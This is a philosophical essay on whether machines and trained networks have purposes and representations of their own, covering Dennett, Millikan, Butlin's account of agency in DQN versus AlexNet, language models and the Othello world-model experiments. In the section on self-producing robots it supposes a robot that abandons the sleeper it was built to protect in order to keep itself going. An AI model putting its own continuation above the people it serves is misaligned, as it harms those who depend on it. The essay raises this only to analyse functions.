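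Two objectives can also give equally short descriptions. Suppose one takes 15 bits to state and leaves four mirrors as exceptions, while a more complicated one takes 30 bits and leaves two. With the exceptions included, both descriptions are about 45 bits long, but they disagree about which mirrors are in the wrong position. Dennett thinks the same can happen with people. Two interpreters might understand Ella's beliefs and desires slightly differently and bet on whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each sometimes wins, and each treats the losses as noise. Dennett holds that both patterns could be equally real.

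*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice doesn't support Dennett's treatment of high-level models as compressed data. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes measuring the interpretation instead, so that a physical system has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This would exclude Putnam's rock, because the table that translates its states needs a new line for every minute.

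### Looking designed and being supposed to pump

Near the end of the dialogue, Petersen wonders whether they have lost what they were looking for. We might describe a heart very efficiently as the result of optimisation for pumping blood, even if it formed by chance in a swamp, but saying that the heart is *supposed* to pump is a different claim.

Suppose Swampman's heart forms with a leaky valve. The shortest description may be "pumps blood as well as possible, except for this valve". The valve is an exception in this description, but an exception is not necessarily a fault. A stray black dot between Dennett's bars is also an exception, and it isn't failing to do anything. The accountant's adding machine is broken, and a physically identical cipher machine is not. If the test is based only on the machines' present state, it can't distinguish them.

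Kumar suggests that if something works for things we care about, it is supposed to go on working, so the standard depends partly on our concerns. Wentworth warns against confusing functions with moral obligations, giving the example of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein, which presumably has the function of getting the virus into cells. The example also counts against Kumar's suggestion, because people would like the protein to fail. Petersen's idea of a function "for itself" handles the example better, since the virus benefits when the protein works. But we then need an account of benefit that doesn't already assume that viruses and animals are supposed to survive.

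Demski had said that Swampman's thoughts would have meaning because we can best understand them as optimised to match the world. A reader, James Diacoumis, objected to this version of teleosemantics on the grounds that nothing had ever optimised those thoughts. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski separates two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process in its past optimised it, and structurally optimised if its present structure looks as though one did. On the structural reading, Swampman has meaningful thoughts as soon as it forms.

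On the structural reading, things formed by accident can have meaning. Somewhere in the universe, gas particles have probably formed the characters "1+1=2" for a moment, and Demski accepts that on this reading they would mean something. One might object that finding the message takes information. If each of the five characters could be any of 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁰ possible strings, so we would expect to search about ten billion random patches of gas to find this one. Specifying that patch would take about 33 bits, the same as writing out the string. Demski doubts that this kind of objection works, because we should be able to consider the patch by itself, but he isn't sure.

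Diacoumis has another way to exclude the gas. In a frog, one mechanism produces a signal and another uses it to aim the tongue. Swampman's brain contains such mechanisms for producing and using signals, and a cloud of gas doesn't. Swampman's thoughts would then have content even though he has no history, but Diacoumis admits that this may not settle what they are about.

Demski also thinks Swampman could soon acquire historically optimised thoughts. Its thoughts might mean nothing at first, but as Swampman looked around and thought about its situation, its brain would start adjusting them to fit the world. The message in the gas, by contrast, falls apart immediately. Shea similarly accepts, according to Landau and Keren, that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it through learning from feedback.

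This is much easier to accept than the claim that Swampman could live for decades without a thought, but it still has an odd result for the first few seconds. If a branch falls and Swampman jumps out of the way, Shea can't say that it jumped because it saw the branch coming, although he might say so if the same thing happened a week later. Landau and Keren are interested in his reply because language models did not evolve either. On Shea's account, this doesn't prevent them from representing things, because functions can also come from learning or design.

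## Whether a vending machine or a robot has purposes of its own

Swampman has neither a designer nor a history, so it is hard to say what any part of it is supposed to do. This is easy to say for most machines, because somebody built them for a purpose. It is harder to say whether a machine has any purpose apart from its builder's.

### Purpose as steering by error

During the Second World War, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short paper that gave an early answer to whether machines have purposes of their own and helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

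*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as reaching a particular object. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully in this sense. A clock doesn't, even though the clockmaker had a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any final position. A gun doesn't either, since someone can fire it at random.

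Such a torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that signals from the goal correct its course. Suppose it is pointing 8 degrees to the right of a ship, and every second it turns back by *k* times the error:

*new error = (1 − k) × old error*

If *k* is 0.5, the error goes 8, 4, 2, 1. If *k* is 1.5, it goes 8, −4, 2, −1, so the torpedo swings from side to side but still settles on the ship. If *k* is 2.5, it goes 8, −12, 18, −27, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that people with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, fail in a similar way. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

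The paper's larger aim was to defend teleology, or explanation by purposes. Scientists distrusted it because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects, as if hitting the ship made the torpedo turn a minute earlier. In a feedback loop, the torpedo turns because of its current error, so the cause does not come after the effect.

The obvious objection is that a thermostat's target belongs to its owner. If she turns the dial from 20 to 15, the device will pursue 15 just as reliably. A defender of the cybernetic account can reply that the setting is physically present in the thermostat, which will keep the room at 20 degrees even if the owner has died. The reply is right that the thermostat steers towards its setting, whoever chose it.

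But we can't tell from the loop alone what the setting is about. Suppose a torpedo steers by the noise of propellers, and a ship tows a noisemaker on a long cable. The torpedo hits the noisemaker, and the error it measures falls to zero, so its feedback has worked perfectly. The navy that fired it will still say it missed, because they wanted to sink the ship. Feedback shows that the torpedo has a target, but we need something else to determine whether that target was the ship or the noise.

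### A coin detector moves to Panama

Dennett argues that for simple machines this something else is always the purposes of the people around them. His example in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) is the part of an American drinks machine that accepts or rejects quarters. It measures a coin's physical properties and enters a state he calls Q when they are right. Some worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put it into Q.

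Now somebody ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 came from American mints, which struck them from the same stock as US quarters, so the detector can't tell the two coins apart. It accepts the same objects as before, but different acceptances count as mistakes:

| Object inserted | Detector's response | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
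| US quarter | Accepts | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Accepts | Mistake | Correct |
| Well-made slug | Accepts | Mistake | Mistake |

Nothing inside the detector has changed. Dennett asks what it means when the machine accepts its first balboa after ten years of service in the United States. He agrees with Millikan that this depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect balboas, the first acceptance is already correct. If it arrived by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing, though later ones may mean something once people start to rely on the machine. Adding a counter that records every coin the machine has accepted doesn't seem to make the question any easier.

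*Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett 1993) replies to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Dennett grants Bennett that a vending machine is an even worse example of a rational agent than a thermostat, and explains that he picked it for that reason. He wanted a case so simple that nobody would dispute what to say about its errors. He challenges those who think human thoughts are different to show which feature of a more complicated system makes its errors depend on anything other than what the vending machine's errors depend on.

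Dennett doesn't think people have such a feature. A tribe might have a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes. The only glug they have ever come across is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it glug too. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas made of hydrogen and carbon. Nothing they have said or done favours either meaning. Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which meaning is correct, so not even the tribe could discover it. His opponents hold that the word must have meant one or the other all along.

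### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's second example is much more like a person. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for over 400 years. You could fix it in one good place, like a plant, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move, find energy and get out of danger.

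You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have built similar robots, which will compete with yours for fuel and fresh water, so it should be able to judge when an alliance is worth the risk. It will work out subsidiary goals from its situation, and some may become projects that last a century. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission. To do all this, it will need to monitor its own states, and it will be able to report what they mean.

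Philosophers who think that artefacts have only derived purposes have to say that the robot merely behaves as if it were planning. Dennett argues that they must then say something similar about themselves. We can set out his argument in five steps:

1. The robot's purposes are only derived, including those its designer never foresaw.
2. They are derived because a design process built the robot to preserve something other than itself.
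3. Human beings also come from such a process, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes.
4. It makes no difference that the robot's designer had foresight and natural selection has none.
5. Therefore, human purposes are only derived.

Step 3 relies on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for genes. Our interests can differ from those of our genes, as when people decide to have no children. The robot's projects can likewise come to differ from what the sleeper wanted. Dennett thinks human purposes are both real and derived, and that a shopping list in the head is no different in this respect from one on paper.

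The weak point is step 4. If a derived purpose is one that a thing has only because someone else intends it, our purposes aren't derived, because genes and natural selection intend nothing. Dennett sees that it would be odd if our literal purposes came from purposes that selection has only figuratively. He answers that the chain of derivation has to end somewhere, and that it is better for it to end in a blind process than in another mind whose purposes would need explaining. But this changes the meaning of "derived", so that a derived purpose is one that comes from an earlier process of design, whether or not anyone intended it. The conclusion is true in that sense, but less surprising.

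The example still raises a difficulty for the other side. Imagine two identical robots, one designed by an engineer and the other produced by ages of blind selection among machines. If intentions are what matter, only the second robot has purposes of its own, although both would always behave the same way. It is hard to see why an engineer's foresight should deprive the first robot of its own purposes. When parents have a child so that someone will run the farm, the child's later ambitions still belong to the child.

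Those who believe in original purposes usually don't base their case on origins. Searle appeals to the causal powers of the brain. Kripke voices the thought that it would be bizarre to deny that we have direct access to whether we mean addition by "plus". An adding machine's user can tell us what the machine is supposed to do, but I don't need anyone else to tell me what I mean. Dennett replies that this is an intuition, not an argument, and that the robot would report on its own states just as confidently. He would treat the robot's reports, like ours, as very good evidence of what the states mean, but not as conclusive.

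Dretske took a position in between. He thought we could build an artefact that *acquired* original purposes by learning, but not one that had them when it left the workshop. After a robot had coped with the world for some years, some of its states might have functions that nobody had assigned to them. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning, so it is arbitrary to say when a state's meaning becomes fixed and errors become possible. Dennett adds that if trial and error can give a state its function within one lifetime, it should also be able to do so over the lifetime of a species. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It hasn't learned to do this and presumably doesn't know why it does it, but the behaviour has a clear purpose.

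### Whether interpretation or function comes first

Dennett and Millikan agree about the detector in Panama, and both trace human purposes back to natural selection. They disagree about what it means to say that selection designed something for a purpose. Dennett thinks that saying so is itself taking the intentional stance. We ask what a sensible designer would have wanted, as if "Mother Nature" had reasons, and if two answers are equally well supported, there is no fact that makes one correct. The panda's "thumb", for example, is an enlarged wrist bone that the animal uses to grip bamboo. For Dennett, there is no fact about whether the bone's real purpose is that of a wrist bone or a thumb, and we call it a thumb because that is the most useful thing to call it.

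In his view, even a human designer's word doesn't settle what an object is for. Someone might set out to make a pocket watch and produce something that keeps terrible time but makes a superb paperweight. He also sees no sharp line between engineers and evolution, since some engineers work by habit and adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them.

Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, reverses the order and argues that the intentional stance works only because of design. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it match the odd arrangement of streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if you thought someone had drawn a map, rather than spilled ink. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if something designed the creature to act sensibly. Otherwise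 they are probably a coincidence, which won't last.

Millikan's argument explains well why we trust our predictions, but it is less convincing as an account of what rationality is. She warns against confusing a fact with the evidence for it, and a creature's history could be evidence that it will keep behaving rationally without being part of what its rationality consists in.

Millikan has a better case against the idea that the purposes that come from natural selection are always open to reinterpretation. Quine's rival translations work because a change in the meaning of one word can be balanced by changes elsewhere. Natural selection has no beliefs or inferences, so no other part of it can be adjusted to compensate. What it favoured depends on what happened, even if most of the evidence is gone. Purposes can still conflict, as in the peacock's tail, whose shape is a compromise between flying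 and attracting a mate, and the description of an effect can be vague, as with the frog. But she thinks these problems are local and don't spread to everything else an animal's states are about.

Millikan also distinguishes between behaviour that follows logically from a design and behaviour that is merely caused by it. This matters for behaviour that nobody specifically designed, such as that of a chess computer Dennett once described, which always brought its queen out early though no line of its program told it to. Human digestion evolved long before chocolate mousse, but digesting mousse is part of what it is for, because mousse contains the kinds of things that it evolved to digest. We could apply the same test to the robot. If it spends a century damming a river for power, the project follows from its design, even though the designer never thought of dams. If a rival talks it into abandoning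 the sleeper, a flaw in its design helped to cause this, but the behaviour doesn't follow from the design. Millikan's account is therefore clear about the dam, but less clear about whether a goal that the robot adopts against its design could ever become its own.

### Reasons that nobody represents

Alex Rosenberg thinks both sides overstate the role of purposes. In *The Disenchanted Naturalist’s Guide to Reality* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he argues that blind variation and passive filtering by the environment explain everything in nature that looks designed. On this view, Darwin explained purpose away, leaving only an "illusion of purpose".

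In an exchange of letters in 2020, Rosenberg asked Dennett by what mechanism natural selection turns reasons into causes, since purposes must make a difference to the physical world if they are real. He could see how people use noises and marks as symbols, but not how nature could have represented anything before there were people.

Dennett argues that there were reasons for billions of years before anyone could think of them. Trees have a reason to grow tall, which is to get more light than their neighbours, and bears have a reason to hibernate. Neither these organisms nor natural selection represents the reasons, which Dennett calls free-floating rationales. *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* compares Darwin's discovery that a process can produce a fine machine without knowing how to make one with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what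 arithmetic is.

Much later, humans began to represent reasons, chiefly in language. Dennett thinks reasons become causes when somebody represents them. A representation is a physical thing, so it can have effects. If a mother tells her son that apples are good for him, the sound of her voice changes what he eats.

The tree example doesn't give Rosenberg what he asked for. Once we know that taller trees shaded their neighbours and left more seeds, we can't predict anything more by adding that they had a reason to grow tall. That description is a useful summary because it groups many species that became tall in different ways, but Rosenberg can accept it and still deny that a purpose caused anything.

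The part about people is more promising. Rosenberg could reply that a representation may have effects, but not *because of* what it represents. Dretske's example is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Perhaps the boy's brain likewise responds only to the patterns of sound in the mother's sentence.

But the two cases differ, because the mother could have whispered, written a note, or said the same thing in another language that her son knows, and he would still have eaten the apple. These messages share a meaning, just as the stockbroker's many ways of ordering 500 shares share an effect on the market. Dennett can therefore point to a real pattern of causes and effects, and the cryptographer's constraint explains why rival readings of the messages are so rare. He hasn't described a mechanism by which meaning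 affects neurons, and someone who insists on one will not be satisfied. By that standard, though, a word processor never makes a printer print either, because voltages cause all the printing. Whether Dennett's answer meets Rosenberg's demand depends on whether a reliable pattern is enough for causation.

The answer applies equally to people and to the survival robot. Suppose the robot works out that the valley floods every spring, stores this as a reason to stay on the hill, and moves the capsule. The stored reason has changed what happened, just as the mother's advice did.

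### Whether only living things can set their own goals

Some biologists reject the comparison between robots and organisms for a different reason. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger argues that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves. A cell builds the enzymes and membranes that keep it going, and these build more of the cell. An algorithm doesn't make the computer it runs on, and someone outside supplies its target. Jaeger adds that engineers keep software as separate from hardware as possible, whereas a living thing has no program that we could remove from its body and run elsewhere.

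In *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2015), J. H. van Hateren agrees that ordinary natural selection produces only apparent goals, and he looks for the source of genuine ones in how organisms vary. His evolutionary models add an internal process that in effect estimates how well the organism is doing. The organism changes more, through mutation or new behaviour, when the estimate is low, and stays much the same when it is high. Van Hateren thinks this makes doing well a genuine goal, because the organism's own estimate helps determine what it becomes.

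Being inseparable from its material doesn't seem to give a thing purposes of its own. An old thermostat with a metal strip that bends as it warms has no software to separate from its material, yet its target is still the owner's. More advanced machines could be inseparable from their material too. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022 that engineers might build "mortal" computers, in which what a chip has learned works only on that chip and is lost when it fails. Such a chip would make the survival robot harder to copy, but the robot's goals would not seem to be any more its own. Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) also stresses that brains have no sharp division between software and hardware, but its argument is about consciousness, which might depend on life even if purposes don't.

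An engineer could try to meet van Hateren's condition by making the robot estimate its chances of lasting until 2401 and try more unusual behaviour whenever the estimate fell. Van Hateren might object that the engineer chose what the robot estimates, whereas an organism's estimate tracks its actual success at surviving and reproducing. But this objection would no longer be convincing if the robots built slightly varied copies of themselves and those with better estimates left more copies.

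Self-production is harder to dismiss, but it wouldn't by itself make the robot's job its own. Dennett's robot looks after itself but doesn't make itself. Suppose a later model mines its own ore and gradually replaces every part, including the tools that make the parts. It would then produce itself much as a cell does, but it would still be guarding the sleeper because somebody once gave it that job.

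It would, however, give the robot a way to do well or badly that doesn't depend on what anybody wanted, which Petersen's idea of a function "for itself" needed. If the river rises and the robot can reach safety only by leaving the capsule behind, it might let the sleeper drown and go on repairing itself for another thousand years. It would then have failed completely as a device for protecting the sleeper but succeeded as a thing that keeps itself going. A thermostat that let the room freeze would have no second standard by which it had done well.

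## What training gives an image classifier and a game player

The engineers who built the thermostat and the survival robot decided what the parts were for, but engineers who train a neural network don't decide what its weights are for. They choose a score, and a computer adjusts the weights to improve that score.

### Choosing a score instead of a rule

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit's programmers trained a general-purpose network on the records of millions of past credit cases. They compared each output with the score a human assessor had given the same person, and the program then changed its weights slightly to bring the two closer. The bank tells Lucie that, with different training data, the same network could have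 learned to estimate people's political affiliation.

Suppose a network has one weight, 3, and multiplies its input by that weight. Given an input of 2, it outputs 6. If the right answer is 4, the squared error is (6 − 4)² = 4. A weight of 3.1 would have raised the error to 4.84 and a weight of 2.9 would have lowered it to 3.24, so the computer reduces the weight. Gradient descent, the usual method for large networks, uses calculus to find whether to raise or lower each weight, for all the weights at once and without trying the alternatives.

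Teleosemantic theories need a process that preserves a feature because of what the feature does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training is such a process. Natural selection changes how common traits are in a population, while training preserves or changes the weights of a single system. In both cases, the feedback depends on the effects of earlier behaviour. Butlin accepts that some things persist because of their effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. He therefore follows Shea in holding that only certain processes, such as learning from feedback, give things functions. He adds that a learning mechanism always has functions of its own, since either evolution or an engineer produced it.

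Mutations in evolution are random, whereas training changes a network's weights in the direction that reduces the error. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this difference is irrelevant, because both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal performance. It may even help their case, because gradient descent, unlike natural selection, responds to how slightly different weights would have performed, even if no network ever had them.

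However, training can't respond to differences that are missing from the training data. If every panda in the training pictures was eating bamboo, weights that responded to bamboo would score as well as weights that responded to pandas. The training history would then give no reason to say that the network's states were about pandas rather than bamboo, just as the history of Fodor's imaginary pond gave no reason to choose between flies and small, dark, moving things.

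### Dretske's conditions for action

If training can give weights functions, it may also be able to give a whole system a goal. Butlin approaches this through Dretske's theory of action, which holds that an action is behaviour governed by thought. On this theory, a type of behaviour B counts as action if:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature E of its environment.
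2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Dretske's theory fits a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds the red pellets good to eat, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. If the state had not correlated with red pellets, pecking in response to it would not have brought food, and the bird would not have acquired the habit. Dretske tries to make content matter to behaviour through the third condition. The glass would have broken whatever the soprano's words meant, but the correlation that gives the bird's state its content also helps explain why the state makes the bird peck.

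Butlin thinks these conditions are too easy to meet, and his counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet gave each category a probability for each picture, and the computer compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the weights. After enough pictures, one pattern of activity inside the network might correlate with pandas and cause the network to give "panda" a high probability. Training would have preserved this link because the pattern correlated with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions. But Butlin finds it unnatural to call AlexNet an agent, since it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its function is to classify pictures, as a heart's function is to pump blood.

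### How credit reaches an earlier move

He contrasts the classifier with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN received the pixels on the screen and chose among the moves available to a human player. Its only other feedback was the change in the score, so nobody told it which move would have been correct.

This makes learning harder, because a move that scores nothing may be necessary for a high score later. DQN therefore estimates a quantity called Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then continues to play as it usually does. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the temporal difference error:

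*R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)*

*R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new situation, and *a′* is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms together are a new estimate of what the move was worth, and the last is the old estimate.

Suppose a game begins in a room with a coin and a key. Taking the coin scores 2 points and ends the game. Taking the key scores nothing but leads to a second room, where opening a chest scores 10 points and ends the game. Let every estimate start at 0, let γ be 0.9, and let each update move the estimate halfway towards the new value. In the first game, the player happens to take the key and open the chest:

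- Key: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate stays at 0.
- Chest: 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate rises to 5.

If the player makes the same moves in a second game, the error for the key is:

*0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5*

The estimate for the key rises to 2.25, more than the coin can ever be worth, although taking the key has never scored a point. A third game continues the process:

| Games played | Estimate for taking the key | Estimate for opening the chest |
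|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

With more games, the estimates approach 9 and 10. DQN can't keep a separate entry for every possible screen, so it uses a neural network to estimate Q. Credit still passes back from later rewards to earlier moves in the same way.

Nothing like this could happen to AlexNet, because calling a picture a panda doesn't affect which picture comes next. Even if it did, AlexNet's training method compares each answer only with the correct label for that picture. Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as the result of a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and that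 it functions to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

This is also how Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. Weights in both networks have functions, because training preserved them for their effects. In DQN, we can also explain an individual output, such as taking the key, by its contribution to the score over the whole game. DQN as a whole plays the game, so he attributes the goal to the whole system. He doesn't mean that DQN has the goal in mind, as a person might. After training, it simply makes the move with the highest estimate.

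On this view, a program that learns how its environment works and then calculates several moves ahead is an agent, as DQN is. A program that calculates ahead using rules its programmer supplied is not an agent, because it hasn't learned. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't one either, because pulling one lever doesn't change the choices it will face next.

### Whether learning matters more than design

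Dennett objected to Dretske that evolution or design should be able to connect states with behaviour as well as learning does. Butlin first answers that far too many things would count as agents without the learning requirement. A thermostat's builders gave it an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that correlates with the season. Neither the thermostat nor the plant seems to be an agent.

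Butlin calls this answer simple but unsatisfying. He suggests that agents may also need some independence from what their designers knew, then grants Dretske the point to move on to other matters. So Dennett's objection still stands. Natural selection favours behaviour for its effects over a whole life, including those that come much later. Getting rid of the other eggs, for example, brings the cuckoo chick more food for weeks. Read strictly, Butlin's definition excludes this behaviour because the chick didn't learn it, even though the behaviour's history is sensitive to later effects in much the way that DQN's is.

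The definition also has an odd result for imitators. Engineers could record what DQN does on millions of screens, then train a second network to give the same answers, just as AlexNet learned to give the right labels. The imitator might play exactly as DQN does, but Butlin says it has no goal, because its training was never sensitive to what the moves led to. Later rewards explain the imitator's moves only by explaining why those moves were in the training data. Butlin similarly accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

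This is harder to accept for software than for Swampman, because people copy software all the time. If an engineer copies DQN's weights to another computer, the copying process is no more sensitive to later rewards than the imitator's training was. Butlin could say that a copy keeps the structure that DQN's learning produced, whereas the imitator's structure came from training on examples. That difference is real and could affect how the two behave on unfamiliar screens. But if the imitator's weights happened to match DQN's, only their histories would differ, and knowing which was which would not help anyone predict what either would do.

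### Language models by the same criterion

Language models first learn to predict text. Given "the cat sat on the", a model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more likely. The model's predictions don't affect what text it sees next in training, so by Butlin's criterion such a model has no goals. When people later use it to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but its training never rewarded it for choosing a word because of what would follow.

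Many models then go through reinforcement learning. An early example was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained with rewards for responses that people judged to be good. The criterion's implications are less clear here because they depend on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, an early word changes the input for every later word, and the reward at the end can make the model more likely to use openings that tend to lead to good answers. This resembles the example of the key and the chest. If the whole response is one output, the model answers a request, gets one score, and moves on to an unrelated request, which is closer to choosing a slot machine. Butlin treats a translation program's output as a whole sentence, which suggests the second reading, but a chatbot that produces its words one at a time fits the first at least as well.

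The uncertainty largely disappears if a model is trained over several steps and rewarded only for the final result, because its outputs then clearly affect its later inputs. For example, it might write code, run it, read the error message and try again. Having a body doesn't make the same difference, since a robot that learned only to reproduce recorded movements would be another imitator, however well it handled objects.

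### A network that kept track of an Othello board

Predicting text may produce states that represent something, whether or not it can produce a goal. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* using the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, and treated the 60 squares where players can move as 60 unrelated words.

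One version learned from about 20 million games of random legal moves. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version that learned from a much smaller set of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

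Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. They used probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input and guess whether each square is black, white or empty. These were the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

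A nonlinear probe could in principle supply the answer itself, as the eight-layer maps did, but this kind of probe did badly on the untrained network.

The researchers also changed the network's activity partway through a calculation until the probe's reading for one square changed to a different disc. If the network was using this information, its predictions should have changed to the moves that were legal on the altered board. The researchers counted each illegal move the network predicted and each legal move it left out as an error. In 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. In 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. This is good evidence that the network used the states the probe had found.

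*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) overturned Li and colleagues' conclusion that the network's record of the board was nonlinear. It found that linear probes work well in the same network if they look for "my disc" and "the opponent's disc" instead of black and white. The first linear probes had failed because they classified discs by color, while the players alternate, so a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next.

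Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar features. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, describe work by Vafa and colleagues (2024), who devised stricter tests for games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that models that did well on the usual tests varied in the coherence of their internal picture.

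The championship network is a real example of Butlin's imitator. It learned from people who were trying to win, and Li and colleagues found that its predictions depended on many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal. It may therefore have learned something about strategy, but its training never rewarded it for winning.

### From text to the world

The lists of moves contained all the information the Othello network needed about the game, but text about dogs or rainstorms refers to things outside the text. In 1990, Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the general difficulty of connecting symbols to what they stand for. He illustrated it with someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each definition leads only to more symbols.

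Cappelen and Dever argue that the meaning of an AI system's states depends on facts outside the system, including its history. They adapt Kripke's idea that a name refers to whatever people originally attached it to, even if later speakers know little about it. Philosophers usually describe this process in terms that fit only human speakers, so Cappelen and Dever look for a more general version. They start from the claim that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history. To explain how the system applies "high risk" to a particular person, they turn to functions.

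Goldstein and Levinstein rely more on what happens inside the network. They argue that a network can predict text by using states that represent the world. A model that has to predict the next word in a physics textbook would do better if some of its states tracked the physics. Training would then preserve those states because they track it, and no other kind of training would be needed.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more cautious about prediction. They require a causal chain from the thing to the state, and a history that gives the state the function of carrying information about that thing. They think the first requirement is easy to meet, because people write about the world they live in and what they write is shaped by it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it, and a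 language model adds one more link to this causal chain.

The second requirement is harder to meet, because predictions are judged only against text. If an article claims that people use only ten per cent of their brains, a model that predicts this sentence has predicted correctly, although the claim is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness. They argue that this gives the model a function of producing true statements, so that a false statement now counts as a failure. As with the beavers' alarms, a model doesn't have to be accurate to have this function.

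Human feedback narrows the gap between reward and truth but doesn't close it, because a rater who believes the ten per cent claim will reward it. Truth leads to approval and approval leads to reward, so training favours the same internal states for both effects. This raises the question that divided Millikan and Neander over the frog. Coelho Mollo and Millière could point out that the company instructed the raters to reward truth, but then the standard would come from the company's intentions and the function would be derived.

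The Othello case is stronger because the rules of the game, rather than anyone's opinion, determine both which moves are legal and the state of the board. In a 2026 post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept that prediction alone may be enough in such limited domains.

### Objections to grounding by training

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 post, compares a language model with a PID controller, a common device that keeps a machine at a set speed or temperature. Engineers tune the internal states of both to guide successful behaviour, and people judge what counts as success. If the controller's states mean something only to the engineers, Kryszak doesn't see why more complicated tuning should make a language model's states any different.

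People chose the score in both cases, and the purpose of the whole device may be derived from theirs. But while the engineers who tune a PID controller know what each of its terms is for, nobody assigned any part of the Othello network the job of recording discs. Li and colleagues wanted the network to predict legal moves, and they had to run experiments to find out which states tracked the board. Since nobody intended these particular states to do that job, their function isn't derived.

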